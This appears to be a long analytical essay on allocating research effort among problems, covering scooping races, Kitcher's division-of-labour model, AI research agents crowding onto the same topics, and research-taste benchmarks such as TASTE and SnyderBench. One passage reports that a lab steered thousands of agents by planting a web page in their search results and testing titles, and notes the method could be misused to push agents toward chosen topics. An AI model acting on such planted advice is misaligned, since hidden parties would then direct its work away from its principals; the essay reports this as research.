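In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1961) argued that it is normal in science for several people to make the same discovery independently. He thought many apparent exceptions arise because a rival saw the published result and dropped the project. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) describes 264 multiple discoveries that he had studied with Elinor Barber. The discoveries came within a year of each other in about a fifth of these cases, but ten or more years apart in about a third.

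We can't tell from Merton's collection what share of all discoveries had rivals, because it contains only those that did. Historians may also disagree about whether two discoveries were really the same. But the gaps between rival discoveries suggest that even if somebody else was always going to make a discovery, the wait could be long enough for the first discoverer to add a great deal.

The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied rivals more systematically in structural biology, where researchers work out the shapes of proteins. Scientists deposit a finished structure in the Protein Data Bank, which usually keeps it confidential until they publish. In *Scooped!* (2025), Hill and Stein identified more than 1,600 races in which two teams had deposited the same structure before either deposit became public. The two teams in each race were almost certainly working at the same time, and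 neither could have copied the other's structure from the database.

The losing team was 2.5% less likely to publish at all and 18% less likely to publish in a leading journal, and its paper received about 20% fewer citations. This penalty was real but far from total, and it was smaller than structural biologists expected when Hill and Stein surveyed them. The losing paper still received about 45% of the two papers' combined citations, so both papers would count as successes under a citation score like Scientific Judge's training labels.

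In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein also studied how competition affects quality. They predicted each structure's citations from features scientists could know before starting. Structures with higher predicted citations attracted more competing teams, were completed faster and scored worse on standard measures of accuracy. A scientist who spends longer improving a structure risks being beaten to publication, so the most promising projects can end up the most rushed. The pattern was weaker among research groups with less pressure to publish first, which supports the view that competition caused it.

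Suppose a result is worth 10 units a year, and a race produces it six months sooner but haste makes it 10% less useful. The one-time gain is 5 units and the loss is 1 unit every year, so the race does net harm after five years unless somebody redoes the work. Haste affected Buckmaster and Alpöge's September papers less because Lean had checked the proofs. But they published sooner than they wanted to, and Buckmaster said that one of the papers "can only be described as AI slop". That week, 25 Fields Medal winners signed a declaration warning that competition among AI companies could damage mathematics.

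### Using a forecast to estimate the wait

Hill and Stein's result suggests a good use for popularity forecasts. A topic that will attract many citations will probably attract many teams, so somebody else is likely to get there soon. If each team has about a 10% chance of solving a problem in any given year, 20 teams will take an average of six months to produce the first solution, and a single team will take about ten years. These are the two waits in the worked example. With n rival teams, each succeeding at a rate of λ a year, the gain from having the result now is roughly

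b / (nλ).

A citation score rises with the number of people working on a topic, but the value of being first is inversely proportional to that number. Doubling the number of teams halves the value, unless the more popular problem is also twice as useful per year. Important problems attract researchers, so the more popular problem may be more useful, but the human gene data suggest that importance rises more slowly than attention.

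The same forecast can thus raise the estimate of b and shorten the estimated wait, so a system needs separate evidence about b to tell the two effects apart. It also needs to count the rivals working on the exact question, which is harder than counting papers on the topic. Martínez-Zoroa told Howlett that most other groups were working on the problem without a force. A forecaster that counted every paper on Navier–Stokes would have greatly overestimated the competition on the forced problem.

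Forecasts of how long a result will take can also be badly wrong when researchers in a field change their minds. Córdoba recalls that ten years ago nobody believed Navier–Stokes had a singularity, but by June 2026 some prominent mathematicians thought a solution was close. Martínez-Zoroa developed his approach in a 2021 dissertation, when few others were likely to do the same. That work may well have saved more time than either AI team did, although this is less certain because the November proof reached the prize question by another route.

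### Hidden rivals and abandoned problems

Anyone relying on published work would have missed the most important rivals in this race. In June 2026, Scientific American's *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* described a team working with Google DeepMind and a mathematician, Steve Shkoller, who had posted a long proof about the Euler equations. It mentioned neither Buckmaster and Alpöge nor the forced approach. On 26 August, Brown University's *From the Lab* (2026) profiled Javier Gómez-Serrano, a member of the DeepMind collaboration. By then, Buckmaster and Alpöge had privately verified their Euler proof.

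A rumour gave OpenAI better information than the literature could, but it led OpenAI to believe that the pair had solved Navier–Stokes, when they had solved the forced Euler equations. If they had solved Navier–Stokes, proving the theorem again would have saved almost no time and would have been worthwhile mainly as a test of the model or for a different proof. Because they had not, the work OpenAI did in response to the rumour came first.

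Rivals respond to each other, so a laboratory cannot treat T as fixed. News of the pair's progress helped bring in a competitor with far more computing power, which finished within days, and the pair then published early. A team that announces its plans may lengthen T by scaring off rivals, or shorten it by convincing them that the problem is solvable. As AI systems get faster, announcements could commonly shorten T for precisely stated problems, because a rumour of success may be enough to make another company try.

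An important problem can also be neglected if everybody uses the same forecast to avoid crowded problems. Suppose five laboratories could each solve such a problem and are all forecast to work on it. Each leaves it to the other four and chooses something else, so nobody solves it. The forecast was reasonable, but it became wrong because the laboratories acted on it. AI agents that share a model and a forecast are especially likely to make this mistake, since they may all reach the same decision at once.

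A public register of who is working on what would help, but teams that fear being scooped have good reason not to sign it. A laboratory can instead leave a crowded problem and return if nobody reports progress by a set date. It still has to decide how many others should stay, and Kitcher's model addresses this question of how to divide researchers among problems.

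## Kitcher's model and AI agents: dividing researchers among problems

A laboratory deciding whether to leave a crowded problem needs to compare what one more researcher would add there with what the same person would add elsewhere. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) makes this comparison for a community of chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can study it with X-rays or guess at its structure and build models. Everybody agrees that X-rays give any one chemist the better chance, so they all use X-rays. In Kitcher's story only model-building could have worked, so the chemists never find the structure.

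Each chemist made a sensible choice, but the community did badly because nobody was using the other method. Earth scientists did better with continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous arguments that no force was strong enough to move the continents, but Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory. Kitcher thinks geology was better off with this stubborn minority than without it, even if du Toit's own choice was unreasonable.

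### What the next researcher adds

Kitcher gives each method a *return function*, which is the chance that the method produces an answer if n people use it. The chance is zero when nobody uses the method, rises with each extra person and levels off at the method's best possible chance, p. One version is

p(1 − e⁻ᵏⁿ),

where k measures how quickly the method responds to extra people. Kitcher applies this to two methods for one problem and assumes, to keep the algebra simple, that they can't both succeed. The same algebra works for two separate problems of equal importance if the aim is to solve as many as possible on average.

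Suppose n researchers working on problem A have a chance of 0.8(1 − 0.5ⁿ) of solving it, and n researchers working on problem B have a chance of 0.4(1 − 0.5ⁿ). Each extra researcher then closes half of the remaining gap to the highest possible chance, which is 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B. The table shows what five researchers could achieve.

| On A | On B | Chance of solving A | Chance of solving B | Problems solved on average |
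|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.775 | 0 | 0.775 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.95 |

The best split is three and two, where one more researcher would add 0.05 on either problem. In general, when returns diminish, effort is best divided so that the next researcher would add the same amount to every problem, or as close to the same as whole numbers of researchers allow.

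If all five choose A, a sixth would add only 0.0125 there but 0.2 on B, 16 times as much. A popularity forecaster might well predict that all five will choose A, since A is the better problem for anyone who ignores the others. The forecast would be accurate, but it would be poor advice for the sixth researcher. It would still be very useful to someone who already had the two return functions, because it supplies the missing number, n.

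For return functions of this shape, Kitcher shows that the best number of people on the more promising option is

n = N/2 + ln(p₁/p₂) / 2k,

where N is the total number of researchers and p₁ and p₂ are the best possible chances. In the example, this gives 2.5 + 0.5 = 3. The more promising option's advantage is a fixed number of people, however large the workforce. With 101 researchers, the best split would be 51 and 50, even though A is twice as promising. By then both problems are so close to their best possible chances that the exact split hardly matters. But a field with many researchers has a weaker case for concentrating them on its favourite problem than a field with few.

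### How credit divides researchers

Kitcher next imagines chemists who care only about winning a prize. If a method succeeds, everybody using it has an equal chance of the prize, so each chemist's chance of winning is the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. With all five researchers on A, each has a 0.155 chance. Moving to B would raise that to 0.2, so somebody moves. The four who remain each have a 0.1875 chance, and following the first to B would lower it to 0.15, so they stay. Five selfish researchers therefore split four and one and solve 0.95 problems on average, compared with 0.775 if each had picked the more promising problem without considering the others.

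In real science, the prize usually goes to whoever makes a discovery first. The philosopher Michael Strevens, in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), explains this rule as a way to divide resources among research programmes to society's benefit. He argues that it works especially well where a second success adds little to the first, even though it looks unfair that a scientist who was days from the same discovery gets nothing.

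Suppose two teams attack the same problem by different methods. One has a 70% chance of success and the other 30%, the chances are independent, and if both succeed, each is equally likely to be first. The weaker team adds 9 percentage points to the chance of a solution, raising it from 70% to 79%. A rule that rewarded every success would give that team credit 30% of the time. Under the priority rule it gets credit 19.5% of the time, which is still more than it contributes, but closer. The priority rule therefore discourages people from joining the weaker team just to collect credit for repeating a result.

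Both accounts assume that researchers know roughly how promising each option is and how many others have chosen it. Kitcher defends this as an idealisation of the rough sense scientists have that too many or too few people are using a method. That is plausible for a small field with regular conferences, but less so when the important rivals are hidden, as they were in the race over Navier–Stokes.

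Strevens's defence also depends on first reports usually being right. In *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017), Felipe Romero draws on studies of science itself to argue that we can't assume this. Where many first reports are wrong, a second team that repeats the work may contribute nearly as much as the first, but the priority rule gives it almost no reason to try. This objection is much weaker for a theorem with a computer-checked proof than for an experiment on 40 volunteers.

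### Why races overcrowd the best problems

With the prize, four researchers choose A instead of all five, which is better but still one too many. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) examine this remaining problem in *On the Direction of Innovation*. They argue that competition draws too many researchers into the areas with the highest returns, even when innovators receive the full social value of their discoveries.

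Their simplest example has two researchers and two problems. Suppose the problems are worth 10 and 6, one researcher alone has a 50% chance of solving either, and two working on the same problem have a 75% chance. The total expected value is 7.5 if both work on the more valuable problem and 8 if they take one each. But when both work on the more valuable problem, each expects half of 7.5, or 3.75, and would expect only 3 from switching, so both stay. The second researcher to join adds just 2.5 to the expected value of work on that problem, and the other 1.25 of that researcher's share comes out of what the first would have expected alone.

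That loss is only about 6%, but Hopenhayn and Squintani argue that the losses over time can be much larger, for two reasons. First, when one team solves a problem, every other team working on it bears the cost of moving to something new, and crowding increases the number of teams that have to move. Second, a good problem left unsolved today will still be available later, so a planner would be less hurried in solving it. Competitors have no reason to save it, because they expect crowding to make every future problem equally unrewarding. In their model, competition eventually reduces the total value of research to what it would be if everybody worked on the least valuable problem that anyone solves.

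Patents don't help, since they reward people only after a problem is solved. Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest subsidising the less profitable lines of research, and raise the possibility of giving researchers rights over a problem before they solve it. Such rights would prevent duplication, but they could let a weak team keep others from working on an important problem for years.

The model assumes a fixed number of researchers who know how valuable each problem is and are rewarded in proportion to the benefit to society. It also assumes either that researchers wastefully duplicate each other's work or that it is hard for them to switch problems. Hopenhayn and Squintani accept that overcrowding may not arise without one of these conditions, because it would then be best to put everybody on the most valuable problem and move them all to the next once it was solved. AI agents can switch fields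 very easily, which removes one of the conditions, but copies of the same agent are especially likely to duplicate each other's work.

A crowded area is not necessarily important, because researchers in this model go where the return per person is highest, which may be a series of easy improvements in a fertile field. Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, likewise find that firms race to discover easy but less valuable things. Hopenhayn and Squintani also cite a later model in which a valuable but difficult problem can attract too few people. A popularity forecast could therefore point to an area that is crowded mainly because it is easy, and readers could not tell this from the forecast.

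### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where money or work does the most good, uses a rule of thumb for choosing problems. It favours those that are important, tractable (meaning that extra work would make progress) and neglected. In the worked example this rule is nearly exact. If n people are already working on a problem that is worth v to solve, the next one adds

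v × p × 0.5ⁿ⁺¹.

Here v is the problem's importance, p reflects its tractability, and the last factor is its neglectedness. With five researchers on a problem, the last factor falls to 1/32 of its starting value. In the usual form of the rule, the value of extra work falls much more slowly, in inverse proportion to the work already under way.

Critics of the rule object that neglectedness matters only as a sign that returns have not yet diminished, and that some problems have increasing returns at first. Kitcher allows for this with a second return function, in which a method needs a critical mass of people. If a problem reaches its best possible chance with ten researchers, the function is

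p(3x² − 2x³), where x = n/10.

With p = 0.4, the first researcher adds 0.011 and the fifth adds 0.059. A problem that already has four people can therefore be a much better choice than an equally promising one that has none. A community can also get stuck on one method, because nobody gains by being the only one to leave. Kitcher's remedy is for a laboratory director to switch and take the graduate students along. A company that runs thousands of agents could similarly move them together with one instruction.

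Neglect can also be a warning, as it was for messenger RNA therapy in 1995. Scoring a problem on both neglectedness and tractability can count neglect twice, since a problem may look tractable merely because nobody has tried it and found out how hard it is. These criticisms are good reasons not to use neglectedness by itself, but they don't count against estimating what the next researcher would add, which the rule was meant to approximate.

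### Why copies of an agent collide

Kitcher's chemists all chose X-rays because they had the same evidence. Copies of an AI model have the same evidence and also judge it the same way, so they are even more likely to agree. Five copies that each compare A with B, without knowing what the others are doing, will all choose A.

Averroes Labs, which studies AI research agents, let 120 agents running on leading models each choose an AI safety project. Fantl (2026) reports in *Dear autonomous researcher* that their choices overlapped as much as an even split over about 60 projects would. A weighted random draw raised that figure to about 890. The figure can exceed the number of agents because it measures how rarely their choices overlap. As a rough comparison, 120 agents picking at random from 60 equally likely projects would cover about 52 of them, and 120 picking from 890 would cover about 112.

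To make the draw, an agent:

1. divides the field into five to ten options and lists two or three example projects under each
2. gives each option a weight for how much promising work it contains
3. has a random number generator pick one option, with the chances set by the weights
4. repeats the process within that option until it has a single question it could test.

The agent has to run code for the third step because language models are unreliable at choosing randomly. It should not lower the weight of a crowded option, since the draw already spreads agents out. Agents that made a list and then took their favourite were not clearly more spread out than agents with no help, so the benefit came from the draw.

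A random draw helps because it lets identical judges act differently without communicating. If each of the five copies picks A with probability two-thirds and B with probability one-third, in proportion to how promising the problems are, they will solve 0.93 problems on average. They would solve 0.775 if they all chose A, and could solve 1.0 if they coordinated. A single agent with no rivals would do better without the draw, because choosing A adds 0.4 and drawing adds only 0.33 on average.

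The main gap in the evidence is that Averroes Labs could not measure how much the draw lowers project quality. In the rough comparison, if a duplicate project adds nothing, drawing is worthwhile as long as the drawn projects are on average at least 46% as good as the favourites. That seems easy to achieve if the weights are at all sensible. But duplicates usually add something (the second researcher on A still adds half as much as the first), so the real threshold is higher. Carrying out a sample of both kinds of project, and having people grade the results without knowing which kind they came from, would show whether drawing is worthwhile.

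Most of Fantl's piece is a letter to AI agents. The letter advises agents that are choosing their own direction to use the draw, and tells them to follow a person's instructions if they have any. Averroes Labs tested about 50 versions by placing a link in the search results of some 5,300 agents. Changing only the title raised the share of GPT-6 Astra agents that used the draw from 4 of 20 to 15 of 16. Orders worked worse than advice. OpenAI agents reviewing the literature never opened the letter in 221 attempts.

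One web page can thus change what many agents decide to study, at least when they look for advice. That is encouraging if the advice is good, but anyone who wanted more agents to study a favourite topic could test titles in the same way, and to a forecaster the result would look like a genuine rise in interest.

The case for spreading agents across problems holds even if they work well together. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, describes an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that multiplying the agents in a cooperating swarm by ten achieves as much as giving a single agent three to five times as much text to work through. If this holds at every size, putting 100 agents on one problem is equivalent to giving one agent 9 to 25 times as much text, while putting ten agents on each of ten problems is equivalent to 30 to 50 times as much in total.

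### How narrow the agents' ideas are

Agents might spread out by themselves if they started from different papers. Tang and Yang tested this in 155 research areas across 12 fields, from medicine to sociology, by giving agents sets of five related papers and asking for a new idea. They measured breadth as the average numerical distance between the ideas' texts, which was 0.554 for the agents and 0.599 for human papers, or 7.5% lower for the agents. The agents' ideas were more concentrated than the human papers in every field except mathematics.

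Using several models closes only a little over a third of the gap to the human figure, with an average distance of 0.570 between ideas from different models. A laboratory that buys its agents from five companies will therefore get somewhat more variety, but less than it might expect.

Tang and Yang's other comparisons are harder to interpret. The agents' ideas were closer on average to the starting papers than later human work was (a distance of 0.322 versus 0.410), but a human paper counted as later work if it cited just one of the five starting papers, perhaps only in passing. The estimated impact of the agents' ideas was 21% lower. Tang and Yang estimated impact from the citations of the 20 most similar human papers, but for real papers such estimates had a correlation of only 0.155 with actual citations.

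About 90% of the ideas had a method missing from the starting papers, but only 10.5% had a new research question. This matters for dividing researchers among problems because agents that keep the questions they are given will mostly work on problems people are already studying.

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* describes the kinds of ideas that models tend to propose. For each of 11,683 published papers, the study identified four to eight earlier papers that probably led to it and gave their titles and abstracts to nine models to generate research ideas. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, then classified all the ideas.

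| | Human papers | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated by connecting separate lines of work | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Main method is to combine or unify existing approaches | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |

Some of this difference probably comes from the instructions, which told the models to look for gaps across the papers they were given. A person who started from an odd experimental result had no such instruction. The difference is so large that the instructions are unlikely to explain all of it, but a test with several prompts would be more convincing.

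Agents that are alike can be less useful as a group, even if each is very good. *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026) compared 25 language models with 13 senior researchers and 60 doctoral scholars on theories of gender and race inequality. Individually, the models beat most of the people at tasks that included predicting new results. But the human theories were more diverse, and combining them improved predictive accuracy more than combining the models' theories did. This is because averaging reduces error less when the errors are correlated. The average of 25 judges' estimates typically has a fifth of one judge's error if their errors are independent, but 72% of it if the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

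### A society of agents

These experiments mostly had agents write ideas in isolation, whereas scientists read and react to each other's work. In a study led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, 936 agents from 35 human-run laboratories did research for twelve weeks and shared a preprint server and chat rooms. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, reports that the agents as a whole produced 936 studies with code and data.

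Two Gemini models compared 202 of these studies with human preprints from the same months, without seeing who had written them. On a ten-point scale, the agents' studies scored 2.01 points higher for experimental rigour, but 0.39 lower for novelty and 0.30 lower for significance. The novelty gap is small, and language models may be poor at detecting a lack of variety in language models' work.

The difference was much bigger in a comparison limited to continual learning (training a model on new material without it forgetting the old), which was the agents' largest line of research. Only 20% of their 125 main studies introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, compared with 90% of 166 human papers. However, the agents had to work with fairly small models, and the human papers had all been accepted by leading conferences, whose reviewers select for novelty. Ordinary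 human preprints would have been a fairer comparison.

In controlled trials within the same study, agents that could see each other's scores crowded around an early leader instead of exploring. Giving agents a forecast that ranks topics by predicted citations might well have the same effect. The study also suggests that changing the rewards can change what a community values. Once negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, the agents cited them just as often, a change that human scientists have long wanted but found hard to make.

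Agents may become less narrow as models improve. The review *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that researchers ran many tests of research agents only once, on models from 2024 and 2025. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) offers some evidence of improvement, since models that reason before answering explored a wider range of ideas than models that don't. But GPT-5.4 had the lowest breadth of the five models Tang and Yang tested, and the 120 agents in the Averroes study still crowded together even though they ran on leading models.

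### Scientists who use AI

AI can narrow research even when people choose the topics. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu, Li and Evans, 2026), published in *Nature*, linked AI use to a 4.63% smaller range of topics. As in Kitcher's story, the individual scientist's interest conflicts with the field's, because a scientist whose own work gains from AI has little reason to give it up just to keep the field's range of topics slightly wider.

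The effect is modest, and it is hard to tell from such records what caused it. Scientists who adopt AI may already have preferred subjects with plenty of data. Evans has since analysed 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025 and found that the range of ideas narrowed after ChatGPT's release, while claims to have found no effect became much rarer. The cause is also hard to identify from this before-and-after comparison, because much else changed in science at about that time, including a rush of researchers into AI itself.

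People may not correct for this by picking the more unusual ideas that AI offers them. In Evans's survey, 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. They favoured ideas that resembled their own and cared more about whether an idea was likely to be true than whether it was new. That preference is reasonable for one scientist with one career, but if thousands share it, their choices will not restore much of the missing variety.

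An operator who controls all the agents can assign three to A and two to B instead of using a draw. Both methods rely on estimates of how promising the problems are, and those estimates may be wrong. Suppose B actually has the 0.8 chance and A the 0.4. Five agents that all choose A will solve 0.39 problems on average, compared with 0.83 if they use the draw and 0.95 if three are assigned to A and two to B. Dividing the work therefore protects the group against bad estimates as well as duplication, and the case for it is stronger when the estimates are worse.

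## TASTE, SnyderBench and TasteVal: experts and results as the standard

Any method of dividing researchers among problems needs estimates of how promising each problem is. A field's past attention is one source of these estimates. A developer could instead ask experienced researchers which proposals they prefer, or run the experiments and look at the results. Both standards are closer measures of a proposal's worth than citation counts, because an expert can prefer a proposal that few people would cite, and an experiment on a fashionable topic can still fail.

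### Ninety-two pairs of proposals

TASTE tests whether AI models can tell which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher prefers. Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals presented to Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred the questions that might have prompted these proposals. The team discarded the poor questions, added some of their own and had the model write 135 new proposals in answer to the final 45 questions.

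Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety read the proposals in sets of three. Four researchers covered each question. They gave every proposal an overall score from 1 to 5 and reported weak, medium or strong confidence in their judgement of each set. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

A pair of proposals entered the benchmark if one researcher, after the discussion, was strongly confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the correct answer. Each proposal could appear in at most ten pairs, which left 92 pairs from 50 proposals.

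To estimate how well an expert would do, Baig and colleagues compared each answer with the scores of researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the person who set that answer. Excluding ties, the scores matched the answers 77% of the time. A more usual comparison, limited to the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals, gave 83%.

The 19 tested models scored between 41% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 60% (Claude Fable 5). With 92 pairs, a guesser's score has a standard error of about five points, so the best of 19 independent guessers would score about 60% on average. The spread of the models' scores is also almost exactly what guessing would produce. Fable 5 may be an exception, because its score rose from 48% to 60% when it did more reasoning. Otherwise the results give little reason to rank one model above another.

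Some of the failures occurred because the models often judged a proposal by how well it answered its question. The researchers had been told not to focus on this, and the models saw the same instructions. In 18 of the pairs, both proposals answered the same question. When the question was visible, Fable 5 was right on only 31% of these pairs, compared with 69% of pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Hiding the question raised five leading models' accuracy on the 18 pairs by an average of 17 points.

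Other failures may reflect different priorities. Baig and colleagues asked the same five models which proposal in each pair was more important, which was more tractable and which was more novel. The models' preferences correlated strongly with their own judgements of importance (0.56 to 0.83), but the researchers' preferences correlated only weakly with those judgements (0.07 to 0.23). The researchers tended to prefer proposals that the models considered more novel (0.36 to 0.51) and less tractable.

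If those novelty judgements follow bell curves, a model that always picked the proposal it considered more novel would have been right roughly 65–70% of the time, better than any of the 19 models did. That rule comes from hindsight on 92 pairs, so it might not work on new ones. But it suggests that models can detect much of what the researchers liked and give it less weight than the researchers did. Putting importance first is not obviously a mistake, although a model may judge importance poorly.

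### What filtering for agreement removes

Researchers who had not spoken to each other agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues raised this to 68% by adding a discussion between researchers and keeping only the judgements they felt strongly confident about.

| | All judgements | Strong confidence only |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 53% | 59% |
| After discussion | 49% | 68% |

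Discussion without the filter did not help. With the filter, it seems to have added nine percentage points, but that is only about one standard error because few judgements passed the filter. The 68% comes from 65 of the 353 comparisons made after discussion. Also requiring a two-point gap raised agreement to 83% for proposals answering the same question, but left only 18 comparisons.

Whether this filtering is a good idea depends on why the researchers disagreed. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a language model sort 129 disagreements by cause. In 37% of them, somebody had misread the proposal, found it confusing, did not know the earlier work or was unsure what the question required. It makes sense to filter these out. But a filter for agreement also tends to remove disagreements in which the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique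 would generalise (23%), or gave different weights to importance, tractability and novelty (21%).

A factual disagreement can be a good reason to do a project. Suppose half of a field gives a safety technique a 90% chance of working and the other half gives it 10%. A decisive experiment would show half of the field that it was wrong, whatever the result. If everybody gives the technique 90%, the same experiment will usually confirm what people already believed. The field would probably learn more from the experiment in the first case, although the second case would give a benchmark cleaner labels.

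The filter also removes close calls, where a funder most needs help, and it can't make up for a shortage of excellent proposals. Only 20 of the researchers' 1,071 scores were a 5, the mark for a proposal comparable to one from a full-time AI safety researcher. In the benchmark, only two of the 50 proposals had a 5 from the person who set the answer. TASTE therefore mostly tests whether a model can separate middling proposals from poor ones, which is a different skill from spotting the rare proposal that deserves a year's work.

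After the filter, two researchers had set 65 of the 92 answers, and one of them had set 38. Other people's scores usually supported the answers, so they are not just two people's quirks. But ten researchers from two organisations are a small sample of a divided field.

Readers of the LessWrong post by Baig and colleagues raised two further objections. One calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, which is hardly enough to find a hidden flaw. Another pointed out that the models had no chance to discuss their judgements. A team member replied that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers do after a discussion. That seems right, since the researchers' agreement was clearly better than chance only after they had talked, and only when they felt confident.

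*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes evaluations in which experts who have spent months on a research question grade an AI agent's attempt at it. These experts know the subject far better than anyone could after ten minutes, but they know that an AI wrote the paper and may prefer their own approach. This grading takes so much work that the study covered only two papers.

### How far reviewers agree

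Peer reviewers judge finished papers and have more time, but they also disagree. In 2014 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on about a quarter of them. This agreement is weaker than it sounds because the conference rejected most submissions, and two committees that accepted papers at random would have disagreed on only about a third.

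Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence ran the experiment as the conference's programme chairs. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), they attributed about half of the variation in reviewers' scores to subjective opinion. They also looked up what happened to the papers over the following seven years. Scores had no correlation with later citations among accepted papers, but among rejected papers, many of which appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to receive more citations.

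Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a doubtful test of that conclusion, and the accepted papers may have been too similar in quality to show a correlation. Still, the conclusion is consistent with Scientific Judge's high accuracy on papers from opposite ends of a conference's ratings. If experts agree mainly about what is bad, a model trained on their judgements will be more useful for discarding proposals than for choosing the best.

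### Better designs for less interesting questions

In one political science test, the model also has to choose the question. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, asked 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, from GPT-3.5 to Fable 5.2, to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. They call the test SnyderBench after Jim Snyder, a leading political economist and one of Hall's former advisers. They gave each model summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers and ran the task 15 times per model, which produced more than 260 usable proposals in total.

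Graders then compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which were which. Some graders were language models, and the others were PhD candidates in American politics who did not know Snyder's work well. They judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly. They also judged which proposal would teach us more about an important question in American politics if nobody knew the answer yet.

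The graders preferred GPT-4's design to Snyder's only 9% of the time. Early models often proposed comparing states that had adopted a policy with states that had not, which cannot separate the policy's effects from whatever led those states to adopt it. From January 2026, almost all new frontier models beat Snyder's published designs. Their designs tended to use natural experiments, in which an accident or rule exposes one group to a policy but not a similar group.

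This is good evidence of a large improvement, but it doesn't show that the models would beat Snyder at designing a study today. Some of the papers are decades old, and political scientists have become much stricter about causal evidence since then. Snyder's designs also had to work with data that existed, whereas a proposal can rely on a natural experiment that seems convincing but turns out to have affected too few counties to give a reliable estimate.

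The models did much worse on the choice of question, where the graders mostly preferred Snyder. His highly cited papers are a demanding comparison because they represent the questions from a long career that other scholars found worth taking up, while the comparison included all of each model's usable attempts. It would be fairer to compare Snyder's papers with the few questions each model ranks as its best, which would also test whether the model can identify its good questions.

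Hall and Myers found no consistent agreement among the human graders about the quality of the questions. This is compatible with the finding that Snyder's were better. Suppose each grader picks Snyder's question 65% of the time, for reasons that other graders don't share. Two graders will then agree about a given pair only 54.5% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from chance, but the overall preference for Snyder's questions will be clear over a few hundred comparisons.

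Hall and Myers suggest several explanations. Models may not yet have learned what makes a question in political science important. Or the quality of a question may not be a meaningful concept in a field like politics, so models have no standard to meet. People may also value a question partly because a person came up with it, and Hall and Myers borrow Alex Imas's term "relational good" for this.

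The last of these fits the experiment poorly, since the graders did not know who had written what, unless they could recognise a machine's prose. The lack of agreement supports the second explanation but doesn't establish it. Weinberg and Weisskopf disagreed about high-energy physics because they had different aims, and each could say what his aim was. Hall and Myers could test this by telling graders whose purposes to consider, such as those of an official who has to redesign a state's primary elections. If agreement rose, the original question was probably too vague. If it stayed near chance, the sceptical explanation would look much stronger.

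### Opinions before the work and results after it

Experts who judge a proposal have to guess how the work will turn out. In a study by Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto, expert reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from rated language models' research ideas as more novel than people's. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the same three had researchers carry out ideas from that study. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) reports that the models' ideas then lost their advantage.

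The researchers in TASTE also seem to have preferred novelty, so a model that learned to match their preferences could learn to write proposals that look worse once somebody tries them. The blinded reviewers in IdeaTaste judged untested proposals too, and their ratings might also have changed after the proposals were tried.

Developers can train a model directly on existing results. For *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) collected 11,488 pairs of published methods from public leaderboards. A model reads the goal of a benchmark and a description of each method, with the results and names removed, and predicts which method scored higher. After training, a small model with 8 billion parameters was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. A version that explains its reasoning before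 answering reached 71.35%.

The figures need careful interpretation. Before training, the small model scored 30% at best, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its gain must have come from learning to answer properly. Most of the pairs were about one, two or three standard deviations apart, so few were near-ties. The training set and the main test set also included methods from the same leaderboard and years, so the model could learn which kinds of method do well on a particular benchmark. Mule and colleagues also tested the model on newer papers from outside language processing, and report that some of the skill carried over.

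A predictor like this could save an AI agent a lot of computing time. If the agent has 100 possible methods for one benchmark, it can run only the ten that look best. But the predictor only compares methods on a given benchmark, so its results don't show whether anyone needs that benchmark.

### TasteVal: the same score with less computing

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well a model designs experiments and interprets the results once it has a problem to work on. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the benchmark's eight tasks secret so that no model can train on them. Their subjects include selecting training data, modelling human preferences and making a model resist hostile prompts.

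The model under test never writes experimental code. It works in a loop:

1. It describes an experiment in words.
2. A coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs it.
3. The coding agent reports the results, including a score on a validation set.
4. The model decides what to try next.

The run ends after 40 hours of computing on one H100 AI chip or 120 hours of elapsed time. Because every model uses the same coding agent, differences in programming skill should matter little.

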